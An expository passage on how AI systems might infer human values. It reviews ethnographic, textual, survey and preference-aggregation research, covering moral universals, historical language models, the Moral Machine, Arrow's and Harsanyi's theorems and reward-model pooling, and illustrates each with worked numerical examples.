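This agreement is impressive, but the study found an average of only 4.4 of the seven values per society. Ethnographers had recorded people approving of respect for property in 54 societies, but of dividing disputed resources in only nine. Curry and colleagues attribute much of this variation to gaps in the ethnographies, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the values.

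That is a reasonable explanation, but nine societies are too few to establish that a value is universal. Even if 28% of all societies rejected the practice, a random sample of nine would include none of them about 5% of the time. A random sample of 54 would miss every such society equally often only if between 5% and 6% of all societies rejected the practice, so the evidence about property is much stronger. Both calculations assume that ethnographers would have reported disapproval as readily as approval.

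### Machine reading of 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used an existing word-counting program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, to analyse 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies, because reading that many by hand takes a long time. For each of the seven values, they drew up one list of words for observing it and another for violating it. The list for family included "clan" and "cousinly", and the list for violations of fairness included "favoritism". They started with their own and colleagues' suggestions, added related words from a large lexical database, and removed the many irrelevant ones. The program then calculated what share of the words in each paragraph came from each list.

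| Behaviour regarded as good | Hand coding, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (the program also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | 58% | 47% |
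| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The program gave the same answer as the human readers for about 80% of paragraphs, but this figure is misleading because any given value is absent from most paragraphs. For example, the human readers found approval of helping family in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The program identified 110 of these but also marked 469 others, so it was right only 19% of the time when it reported the value. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, ranged from 0.08 to 0.25.

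Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the program overestimates how common the values are. They argue that the overestimate is probably similar everywhere, since paragraphs from the original 60 societies use moral words about as often as those from the additional 196. If so, the values are about as common in both groups. The argument is plausible, but it makes the larger study a rough check on the smaller one rather than a separate measurement.

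One passage that the program picked out uses the vocabulary of heroism to say that the !Kung San of southern Africa have no ideal of honour or of brave, aggressive masculinity. The researchers also found two ethnographers who disagreed about the Navajo. One wrote that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt and favour, and the other that they see no moral obligation to repay a gift. A machine that learns from ethnographies learns outsiders' interpretations of what a society values, and these may be wrong.

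### Broad categories

Agreement is easier to find when the categories are broad. "Helping your group" covered friendship, teamwork, following local customs and going to war. Coders could also count a phrase such as "family loyalty" or "property rights" by itself as a sign of approval, so positive observations were easier to obtain than negative ones.

Curry and colleagues accept that narrower categories would have reduced the agreement. They point out that societies differed considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A society that punished people for helping slaves escape and one that had abolished slavery would both count as respecting property if both condemned theft. A machine that had learned only that humans respect property would therefore have too little information to decide how to treat a runaway slave.

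The study couldn't measure how people rank these values either. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family first and others put the group first. Since preferences are rankings, two societies can share every value on the list and still prefer opposite outcomes. If Ruth's cousin steals from the village shop, for example, everyone in one village might expect her to protect him, while everyone in another might expect her to report him, even though both villages value family and the group.

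The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the paper, was uncertain what evidence would count against the theory. It allows people to condemn cooperation that gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other to rob a bank. Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk thief similarly. Bloom also objected that cooperation doesn't explain all the moral views that people everywhere have about sex, the treatment of the dead and hitting strangers. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* likewise criticises the theory for neglecting disgust. These objections matter less if we only want to know whether the seven values are widespread. But they show that other values could be just as widespread, because the researchers looked only for those seven.

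The strength of people's values may also depend on their circumstances. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups that used money and traded with other communities gave more prominence to trust, helping others, and moral rules that apply to strangers as well as neighbours. Enke offers tentative evidence that trade caused part of this difference. The finding fits a conjecture by Curry and colleagues that fairness was rare in their sample because people in those societies seldom dealt with strangers as equals. If that is right, a value can be missing from a society because its members haven't needed it yet.

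### Slavery in two centuries of books

Ethnographies usually describe a society at one time, so researchers need dated records to follow changes in values. Books are the largest source of these. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) used English books from 1800 to 1999, containing about 850 billion words.

Their method relies on *word embeddings*. A program gives every word a position in a space with many dimensions, so that words used in similar surroundings end up close together. The researchers used a separate set of positions for each decade, rotated to make the decades comparable. They then took lists of words for virtues and vices and found the average position of each list. If a word is at distance d₊ from the virtues and d₋ from the vices, the method gives it this probability of being on the side of virtue:

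P(virtue) = exp(−d₊) / [exp(−d₊) + exp(−d₋)]

In an invented example, "slavery" is 2.0 from the virtues and 2.1 from the vices in one decade, which gives it a 52% probability of being classed as a virtue. If the distances later become 2.4 and 1.6, the probability falls to 31%. In the real data, "slavery" started near the border between virtue and vice in the early 1800s and moved steadily towards vice, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War.

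Xie and colleagues removed one virtue or vice at a time from the lists and used the method to classify it. In the 1990s data, it classified 90% of the words correctly, so the positions do contain moral information. Other results are reasons for caution. "Cheerfulness" was among the ten words that moved fastest towards vice, though English speakers have surely not come to disapprove of cheerfulness. "Gay" became a moral topic largely because the word acquired a new meaning. The method tracks which words appear near a given word, and these can change even when nobody's opinion of the thing has changed.

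A change in who writes can have the same effect. Suppose 20% of one group's books condemn slavery and 90% of another's do. If the second group writes a tenth of all books, 27% of books condemn slavery. If it later writes half, the figure rises to 55%, even if every author would have said the same thing at both dates.

The early position of "slavery", halfway between virtue and vice, also hardly reflects the opinions of enslaved people, who knew most about it. In 1860 there were nearly four million enslaved people in the United States, and many Southern states had made it illegal to teach them to read.

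### Language models of past centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use old texts to help AI systems learn how values change. They worry about *value lock-in*, in which widely used AI systems reinforce the moral mistakes of their own time. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they took two sizes of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and trained each one further on texts from that century. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past.

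To compare the models, the researchers ask them thousands of questions, such as whether it is more important to be a team player than to express oneself. They summarise each model's answers as 19 numbers and measure how similar these are between models. They then set tasks for alignment algorithms, which are methods for training an AI on people's preferences. In one task, the algorithm sees each century's preferences in turn and has to keep up with them. In another, it also has to match the preferences of later centuries. In a third, the AI's answers influence the simulated people.

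The best scores were 7.0 out of 8 for keeping up with changing values and 31.7 out of 45 for predicting them, each from an algorithm that learned only the current century's values and made no forecast. One forecasting method, which extended the most recent change in a straight line, did slightly worse. If an answer had changed from no to yes, it predicted an even stronger yes. Qiu and colleagues describe their results as exploratory.

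These comparisons can show whether an algorithm handles changing preferences, but they are poor evidence of what people valued in the 13th century. All the models started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. Another modern language model had cleaned the old texts and translated them into modern English. When the researchers asked the large 13th-century model about God and the king, its output described the king in many monarchies as "often seen as a representative of God on earth", which is how a modern encyclopedia would describe the belief rather than how a medieval believer would state it.

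The models for every century gave similar answers to questions about basic moral rules. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the models may be similar because they are all versions of Llama 3. The texts are nearly all in English, and the mixture of sources changes over time, so a century can look more religious because more of its surviving books are sermons. The researchers acknowledge both problems and accept that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical values.

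Training a model only on old text would avoid the influence of Llama 3. In 2025 a student, Hayk Grigorian, built a small model from London texts of 1800 to 1875. He gave it an opening phrase about 1834, and its continuation mentioned Lord Palmerston and protests in London. He then found that there had been protests that year. This one example suggests the model had learned some facts about the period, but it doesn't test whether the model's values match those of Londoners at the time.

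In December 2025, researchers in Zurich and Cologne announced Ranke-4B, a family of language models trained only on text written before fixed dates, the earliest being 1913. They warn that the models do not mirror public opinion, because published text leans towards educated people and dominant views. A good test would compare such a model's answers with evidence its developers had kept out of the training data, such as referendum results.

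### Moralising gods and missing records

The record has gaps as well as biases, and a mistake about the gaps can reverse a result. Harvey Whitehouse, who co-wrote the study of 60 societies, also led a well-known 2019 paper in *Nature*, in which researchers tested whether belief in moralising gods, who punish people for wronging each other, had helped societies to grow large. They used a database covering 414 societies over 10,000 years, and concluded that such gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people.

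Bret Beheim and colleagues found that 61% of the entries in the data had no information about moralising gods. Most of these entries described societies of fewer than a million people. The analysis had treated every gap as evidence that the society had no moralising god. When Beheim and colleagues used only the known values, or filled the gaps with standard statistical methods, the order was reversed and the gods came first.

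A small example shows why the coding mattered. Suppose we have ten small societies. Two left records of a moralising god, one left records that show it had none, and seven left no relevant records. If we count those seven as having no moralising god, 20% of small societies had one. If we leave them out, the figure is 67%. Suppose also that 90% of large societies had such gods. The first method makes it look as if societies gained moralising gods as they grew, while the second suggests that they usually had them already.

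Excluding cases with missing data can also bias the results, because the gaps aren't random. Societies tend to adopt writing as they grow, so a small society's beliefs may be older than its first documents. Beheim and colleagues also had doubts about the remaining data. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. They have since analysed a revised version of the database and still conclude that moralising gods did not drive the growth of societies, so the historical question remains open.

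*Gods are watching and so what?* lists several weaknesses of databases built from ethnographies, including missing data, unrepresentative samples of cultures, and outdated coding rules, such as those on whether a moralising god must also be a creator. Missing data also limits what the study of 60 societies can show about fairness. Ethnographers didn't mention fairness in 51 of those societies, so their accounts don't show whether people there were fair or valued fairness.

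### Conduct, consent and survival

Even a complete record of what people did could mislead us about what they valued. Suppose Hannah was a kitchen maid who couldn't write. Her employer's account book shows that she stayed for thirty years at £12 a year, and his letters describe a contented household. A machine that read both might infer that Hannah was happy with her position. But the account book doesn't show whether she could have found other work, and the letters contain only her employer's opinion.

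Literate and powerful people wrote most of the surviving record, so it reflects their values better than other people's. Some sources tell us more about everyone else. In 1792 the British Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, with about 390,000 signatures. Far more people signed than wrote books, and they objected to the trade at about the time when the word "slavery" was near the border between virtue and vice. In the 1930s, an American government project interviewed more than 2,300 people who had once been slaves. Most of the interviewers were white, however, and Black people in the segregated South had good reason to be careful about what they told white people. Court testimony, songs and the diaries of ordinary people can also help.

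Coercion is a problem for any method that infers preferences from choices. An enslaved man who picked cotton all day did so under threat of a whipping, so his work shows only that he preferred picking cotton to being whipped. People's behaviour after the threat ends is better evidence of what they value. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that after emancipation, freed people in the cotton South worked between 28% and 37% fewer hours per person, which revealed a preference for shorter hours that coercion had hidden. Escapes, revolts and migration provide similar evidence.

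The absence of a revolt is much weaker evidence of consent. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that people reject their rulers. Revolt is dangerous, so people who reject their rulers have only a 2% chance of revolting in any year, while people who accept them never revolt. After ten years without a revolt, the probability that the people reject their rulers has fallen only to 45%.

Some historical events don't reveal anybody's preference. Suppose a village of 100 families has 100 sacks of grain, one for each family. A rumour of shortage spreads, and every family tries to buy a second sack in case the others do. Fifty families end up with two sacks and fifty with none, although nobody wanted their neighbours to starve. Similarly, two countries can arm because each fears the other, and so bring about a war that neither intended. A machine that applied inverse reinforcement learning to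 history as if humanity were a single agent would have to conclude that humanity likes wars and famines, since it keeps producing them. To find out what people wanted, a historian would look at what they expected when they acted, using private letters, minutes of meetings or records of what traders paid for grain. Some of these documents show that somebody did want a war.

A practice can also last for centuries without much support. Chinese families once bound their daughters' feet, which crippled them. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that parents who disliked the custom still followed it because a daughter with natural feet could not find a good husband. Reformers therefore asked families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one rural area that Mackie discusses, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99%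 in 1889 to zero in 1919. If most parents had valued the practice for its own sake, it would probably not have collapsed so quickly.

Values that people sincerely hold can also disappear. The Shakers, an American religious community, valued celibacy and had several thousand members in the 19th century. Only a handful remain, mainly because they had no children and attracted few converts. Groups that have many children or conquer their neighbours pass on more of their customs, and often more of their documents. A machine that counted surviving customs would partly measure which groups had grown.

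### What evolution favoured

Biology offers evidence that doesn't depend on who could write. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggest dividing human values into what we share with other mammals, what human thought adds, and what thousands of years of culture add. For the first part, they draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems in the brains of mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic and play. He linked panic to separation from a parent or companion.

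This could supply part of a prior for a machine. A machine with knowledge of mammals would predict that Ruth would be distressed if somebody took her child away, even though she has never had a reason to write this down. Such a prior would be useful for the things people leave out of texts because everyone takes them for granted. But the machine could not infer from it whether Ruth prefers tea, or how she would weigh her child's wishes against her own health.

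People's desires can differ from what evolution selected them for, and a mechanism in Heylighen's evolutionary account of values helps to explain why. Animals that eat poison tend to die, but an animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits out a bitter berry before the berry does any harm. Heylighen calls this dislike a *vicarious selector*, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because it does in advance what natural selection would otherwise do by killing the animal. The animal spits out the berry because it wants to be rid of the taste, without any wish to maximise its number of descendants.

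Such selectors are only proxies for survival and reproduction, so they can be inaccurate. Ruth's coffee tastes bitter but does her no harm. Couples use contraception because they want sex and companionship without another child, so a machine that tried to maximise the number of their descendants would be working against their wishes.

Selection can also favour feelings that people would rather not have. Suppose an animal uses 1 unit of energy to run away, while a leopard's attack does as much harm as losing 1,000 units. The animal does best if it runs whenever the chance of a leopard is above one in a thousand, so nearly all of its alarms may be false. Someone who has inherited such anxiety has good reason to want less of it. The same applies to revenge, which Curry and colleagues count as a form of reciprocity. They cite data showing that 48 of 80 cultures prescribe it. Revenge may have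 helped our ancestors by deterring cheats, but that gives someone today no reason to want a machine that takes revenge for them.

### Trends and progress

The change in attitudes to slavery looks like moral progress, and Qiu and colleagues give abolition as an example. They say their approach is neutral about the direction of progress, but their scores for prediction and for influence on the simulated people give more credit for being close to later centuries. This amounts to assuming that later values are better. The same rule, applied in 1938, would have counted the changes in Germany since 1928 as progress.

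Extrapolating a trend runs into the same difficulty. The Atlantic slave trade grew through most of the 18th century, so a forecaster in 1750 who extended the trend would have predicted more slavery. We regard the later turn against slavery as progress and its earlier growth as the opposite, although both are trends in the same record.

Perhaps the historical record can supply its own standard for judging values. One candidate is consistency: values improve when people notice a contradiction and remove it. American abolitionists quoted the Declaration of Independence to slaveholders who claimed to believe it, and asked how people who were created equal could own each other. But consistency did not require slaveholders to reject slavery, because they could give up the belief in equality instead, as Senator John C. Calhoun did in 1848 when he denied that all men are created equal.

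Another possible standard is the judgement of people who have lived both with and without slavery. Their judgement has more force because they know what each is like, but they disagreed. Very few freed people wanted to be slaves again, while many former slaveholders wanted slavery back. Following the majority would favour abolition in the United States, where enslaved people had outnumbered slaveholders by about ten to one, but it would favour slavery in a country where a large majority kept a few people as slaves. Anyone who thinks slavery would be wrong there too is relying on a standard other than majority preference.

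## Surveys and the step from individuals to groups

Researchers can ask living people what they want, including many who will never publish anything, but they can't ask the people of 1860. In a survey, they ask everyone the same question, so the answers are easier to compare than letters or customs. But the wording can change what people say, and researchers still have to turn thousands of individual answers into a claim about the group.

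### Forty million decisions about car crashes

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors to a website about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, a car was about to crash and the visitor chose which of two groups it should kill. The dilemmas varied in nine factors, including group size, the characters' age, sex and social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the characters were people or pets.

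The researchers calculated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival, averaging over the other factors. Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's, so visitors saved the young in about three out of four dilemmas between young and old.

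The strength of these preferences varied between countries. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and strongest in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly.

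About 493,000 visitors filled in a survey about themselves. Their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to their preferences, and none reversed the direction of a preference. This doesn't show that individuals agreed, because men and women could have the same average preference even if each sex were deeply divided.

The visitors had chosen to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want. The huge number of decisions doesn't correct for this self-selection. If 70% of the people who visit such a website would save the young but only 50% of their country would, data from another million visitors will only make the 70% estimate more precise.

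### Equal treatment as a third option

The website also never let visitors choose to treat both groups equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that it therefore recorded a preference for unequal treatment that people don't have. They asked 2,352 people in Britain and the United States how self-driving cars should be programmed. Half had to choose which of two groups to save, and 87.7% of them chose women over men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did so.

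In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's first study. The first two options mentioned killing, but the third offered to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". They point out that such a car would kill children and old people indiscriminately, which sounds less appealing. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though it was still 92.6% for gender.

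Awad and colleagues add that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices. But about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment of children and elderly people. If 80% of the website's visitors had ignored age and the other 20% had always saved the young, the gap in survival would have been 20 percentage points, but it was 49. So either the two groups had different views, or many people discriminate by age in particular cases but reject it as a policy.

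The website also let visitors move sliders to show how much each factor should count, with the middle position meaning equality. Among 585,531 users, the strong preferences for humans, larger groups, young people and lawful pedestrians remained, but the preference for high-status characters disappeared, as the most common answer was equality. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have nudged users towards repeating those choices.

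Awad and colleagues accept that the two methods may draw out different parts of preferences that are inconsistent and not yet settled. This seems likely for a situation almost nobody has faced. A carmaker that treated the forced choices as public instructions would build a car that discriminates by social status, even though people reject this when given the option. Bigman and Gray argue that forced choices between black and white pedestrians might similarly reveal a bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

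### Patience and trust in 76 countries

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) took nearly the opposite approach in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. For their Global Preference Survey, they questioned about 80,000 people, chosen to represent the populations of 76 countries. The survey measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and how readily people return favours or punish unfairness.

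Before the survey, the researchers ran experiments with real money and tested which questions best predicted people's choices in them. For patience, the best predictor was a choice between a payment today and a larger one in a year. If someone chose to wait, the later payment was smaller in the next question. Otherwise, it was larger. Five such choices placed each person at one of 32 levels of patience. The final score combined this level with the person's own rating of their willingness to wait.

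The ten most patient countries were all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and the ten most willing to take risks were all in Africa or the Middle East. In 95% of countries, women were less willing to take risks than men. But only about 10% of the variation in these preferences was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

Some of the variation within countries is measurement error, because people give different answers on different days. Falk and colleagues estimate that even if the questions were very unreliable, correcting for this would raise the share of variation between countries only to about 30%, and they are confident that the share doesn't exceed half. A machine can therefore learn little about a person's preferences from their nationality. For example, the United States, Canada and Australia averaged 0.73 standard deviations above the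 world mean for patience, and South American countries averaged 0.21 below it. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen South American would be more patient than a randomly chosen person from one of the other three countries about a quarter of the time.

This survey is a much better basis for a prior than the crash website, because its sample is representative and the answers predict behaviour. But it covers less of what people care about. For example, two people might be equally patient while one is saving for a pilgrimage and the other for a motorbike.

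### Quitting TikTok alone or together

Even accurate information about each person's choices may not reveal what a group wants. The families in the last section bought extra grain because they feared that others would do the same, but they did not want a shortage. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured a similar problem among American college students who use TikTok and Instagram.

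They first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everybody else kept using theirs. A computer then generated an offer. If it was higher than her figure, she could be selected to quit and receive the offer, and if it was lower, she would keep her account. This gave her a reason to be honest, because exaggerating could only make her miss an offer she would have liked. On average, students wanted $55 to quit TikTok and $47 to quit Instagram.

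The researchers then described a larger study in which all participating students at the university would deactivate their accounts. Under that condition, the average user was willing to *pay* $24 for everyone, including herself, to leave TikTok, and $6 for everyone to leave Instagram. When asked why they still used the apps, students most often mentioned fear of missing out.

This resembles the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither confessed. The averages for TikTok produce the same structure. If we treat them as the values of one student, and count a campus without TikTok as zero, we get:

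| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have quit |
|---|---|---|
| She uses TikTok | −$24 | +$39 |
| She quits | −$79 | $0 |

The −$24 means that she would pay $24 for her and the other students all to quit TikTok. Quitting alone would leave her $55 worse off than she is now. She would need $39 to quit after the other students had been asked to, according to her answer to a third question. She is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, but she would prefer that nobody used it.

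A machine that watched her open the app every day could correctly infer that she prefers using it to being the only one who quits. It would be wrong to infer that she is glad TikTok exists, because a world without it was never among her options. Jeon and colleagues identified this difficulty with guessing a person's set of options, and more data about her viewing would not remove it.

The dollar amounts warrant caution. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The large deactivation would also happen only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. But students placed a large positive value on keeping everybody's navigation apps, so they didn't simply dislike phone apps or enjoy depriving others of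 them.

The Instagram result also raises the question of whether we should measure a group's preference by counting students or by adding up the dollar value each places on the outcome. Only 46% of Instagram's users would pay for everyone to leave, so a vote might keep it. But those who wanted it gone felt strongly enough that the average dollar value favoured removing it.

### Arrow's theorem

Counting people works well when there are two options. With three, it can fail to produce any ranking. Suppose a village has money for one project, and Ruth and two neighbours rank the candidates:

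- Ruth prefers a park to a library, and a library to a pool.
- Sam prefers a library to a pool, and a pool to a park.
- Tess prefers a pool to a park, and a park to a library.

Of three people, two prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no method of combining their rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking and also satisfy three modest conditions. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too. The second is that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. The third is that no single person's preferences always prevail.

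Voting can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem, because many real groups have preferences that never form a circle, and a group could give up one of the conditions. But a machine can't find the right method by studying people's rankings more carefully, because the difficulty remains even when it knows them all perfectly.

### Harsanyi's sum

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose 100 villagers must choose a site for a new hall. Sixty prefer the green by 1 unit, because it has a slightly better view. Forty prefer the bus stop by 10 units, because they can't drive. A majority vote picks the green. But the sixty would gain 60 units in total from the green, while the forty would gain 400 from the bus stop, so the total benefit is 340 units higher with the bus stop.

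John Harsanyi, also an economist, gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain how AI researchers have adopted it. The argument assumes that every person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which treats a gamble as worth the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It assumes that the machine's preferences obey them too. Finally, if everyone prefers one option, the machine must prefer it. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum:

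U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The proof relies mainly on gambles. Suppose one plan gives Ruth 10 and Sam 0, another gives Ruth 0 and Sam 10, and a third gives each of them 5. A coin toss between the first two plans is worth 5 to each of them, so both are indifferent between the toss and the third plan, and the machine must be too. It therefore can't give equality any extra value, even though the toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself has a reason to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

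The assumptions are also hard for real people to meet. The theorem requires everyone to agree on how likely each outcome is, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people can always compare their options well enough to have a utility function.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, by imagining someone who has to choose a society without knowing which of its members she will be. Equal weights still require a common unit of utility, and we can't infer one from choices. If we divide the forty villagers' utilities by ten, their choices stay the same, including among gambles. But the sum now favours the green by 20, and a vote of 60 to 40 is consistent with both sets of utilities.

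Other kinds of behaviour seem to offer a unit, but each depends on a further assumption:

- **Consistency of choice.** Under noisy rationality, someone who almost always picks the bus stop appears to care more than someone who wavers. But a careful person with a mild preference can choose as consistently as a careless person with a strong one.
- **Money.** A rich villager might pay £50 for a better view when a poor one can't spare £5 to be near a bus. Adding up pounds, or the students' dollars, assumes that money is worth the same to everyone.
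- **A fixed scale.** We could give everyone's best option a score of 1 and their worst a score of 0. This gives a villager who hardly cares where the hall goes the same influence as one who would never be able to reach it.

People make such comparisons every day. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of one person who finds a mask inconvenient and another who would become severely ill without it. Almost everyone would give the illness more weight, but they could not reach this judgement just by counting the two people's choices, because it relies on knowing what illness does to people and thinking that it matters.

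### Disagreement in pooled training data

AI developers already combine people's preferences, often without describing it that way. They pool many people's comparisons of a chatbot's answers and train a program to give each answer one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when the data omit something that affected the comparisons, such as who made them. It calls this *hidden context* and proves that the usual method then amounts to a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which ranks options by how often they win across all comparisons.

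Imagine that 100 people compare three replies to someone who has shared a poem. Sixty like the blunt reply best, then the tactful one, then the gushing one. Forty like the tactful reply best, then the gushing one, then the blunt one. If the program sees every comparison equally often, the results are:

| Reply | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Tactful | 40% against blunt, 100% against gushing | 70% |
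| Gushing | 40% against blunt, 0% against tactful | 20% |

The tactful reply gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer the blunt one. The tactful reply may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the developers had left out the gushing reply, the blunt one would have won by 60 to 40. The ranking of two replies therefore depends on a third that hardly anyone wants, which breaks one of Arrow's conditions.

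It also gives people a reason to lie. If the sixty pretended to prefer the gushing reply to the tactful one, the averages would become 60% for blunt, 50% for gushing and 40% for tactful, and the sixty would get their first choice.

A single score also can't show whether people were indifferent or divided. *Distributional preference learning* therefore estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some people had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. Answers to dangerous requests had a wide range of scores because the two groups disagreed about them, with one group liking answers that the other strongly disapproved of. A chatbot that took the low end of the range into account was harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

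Later work tries to represent the disagreement itself. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Daniel Halpern and colleagues learn a collection of reward functions instead of one. If 30% of people prefer the first of two answers, about 30% of the reward functions should give it the higher score. The method doesn't require data on who made each comparison.

However, this anonymity can hide which answer is a compromise. Suppose half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly, and B is everybody's second choice. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every comparison still splits evenly, but now A is everybody's second choice. A developer looking for a compromise couldn't tell from the anonymous comparisons whether it was A or B, but could if the data recorded who made each comparison.

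In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang study how far a method can fall short of the highest average utility when it uses only noisy comparisons, which don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Some shortfall is unavoidable in the worst case, but the standard method can do much worse than one that looks for answers no alternative would beat in a vote. Their measure assumes that different people's utilities share a scale, so it shows how much average utility can be lost by ignoring the strength of preferences, but not how to measure that strength.

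Developers also have to decide which question people should answer when they make comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write out copyrighted stories. Most users in this example say yes, but that doesn't show they think the chatbot should do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, and that people directly exposed to a harm might have more say about what counts as harmful. Both proposals are reasonable, and both depend on a judgement about whose answers should count most.

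### Cruel and envious preferences

A sum that weights everyone's preferences equally includes the wish to see other people suffer. Suppose a robot could improve Omar's welfare by 10 units without taking anything from anyone else, but three neighbours hate him, and each loses half a unit for every unit he gains. Helping him would add 10 units to the sum and subtract 15, so a robot that maximised the sum would not help him, and with enough hostile neighbours it would harm him.

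To address this problem, Harsanyi proposed in 1977 to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, malice and envy from the sum. Russell lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and he discusses Harsanyi's proposal at more length in *Human Compatible*. He thinks it reasonable for designers to intervene cautiously against preferences for other people's suffering, but he finds envy and pride harder cases.

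One of the neighbours, Dan, shows why. Suppose Dan isn't malicious, but feels worse the further he falls behind Omar:

Dan's utility = Dan's welfare − ½ × (Omar's welfare − Dan's welfare)

This equals 1½ times Dan's welfare minus half of Omar's. Dividing by 1½ gives Dan's welfare minus a third of Omar's and doesn't change any of Dan's choices. Dan therefore behaves exactly like someone who cares about himself and bears Omar a mild grudge, so a machine that excluded the grudge would also exclude the envy. Envy is far more common than sadism, and much of what people buy and work for depends on how they compare with others.

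Some hostile preferences may be admirable. The Global Preference Survey asked how willing people were to punish someone who had treated *others* unfairly, and Falk and colleagues interpret this as willingness to enforce social norms. A man who wants his cruel former employer's business to fail might be seeking justice or revenge. To decide whether to exclude his preference, a machine would need a standard for what the employer deserves. It could infer from people's preferences what they think he deserves, but if most of them enjoy cruelty, it would have to evaluate that opinion too.

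Exclusion also undermines the argument for adding utilities. Suppose Dan and Omar hate each other so much that each loses 2 units for every unit of welfare the other gains. A plan that gives both of them 1 extra unit of welfare leaves each worse off in his own view, so both reject it. A machine that ignored the hatred would choose the plan anyway. That may well be the better decision, but it violates the rule that the machine must follow a unanimous preference, and Harsanyi's theorem depends on that rule.

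### Norms negotiated for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate, instead of a single ranking that represents humanity. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A personal assistant should serve its user's interests but refuse if he asks it to harm his neighbour. On this view, the rule that assistants may not harm outsiders protects Omar from his neighbours, and nobody has to measure how much they would enjoy harming him.

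They also give practical reasons. A machine that served humanity's combined preferences would need an impossible amount of information and computing power, and the companies able to build it would have little incentive to make it impartial. People can discuss a short list of norms more easily than a utility function. Bigman and Gray's results offer some support for this. Of 993 Americans given descriptions of two self-driving cars, 89.9% preferred the one that ignored age, gender and status. One would expect far less agreement about which particular pedestrians to save.

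Negotiation can also reach a decision without a common unit for comparing one person's preferences with another's. Suppose the forty villagers who can't drive offer to do all the painting if the hall goes by the bus stop. If each of the other sixty would rather skip the painting than have the better view, and each of the forty would rather paint than lose the bus stop, all 100 prefer the deal.

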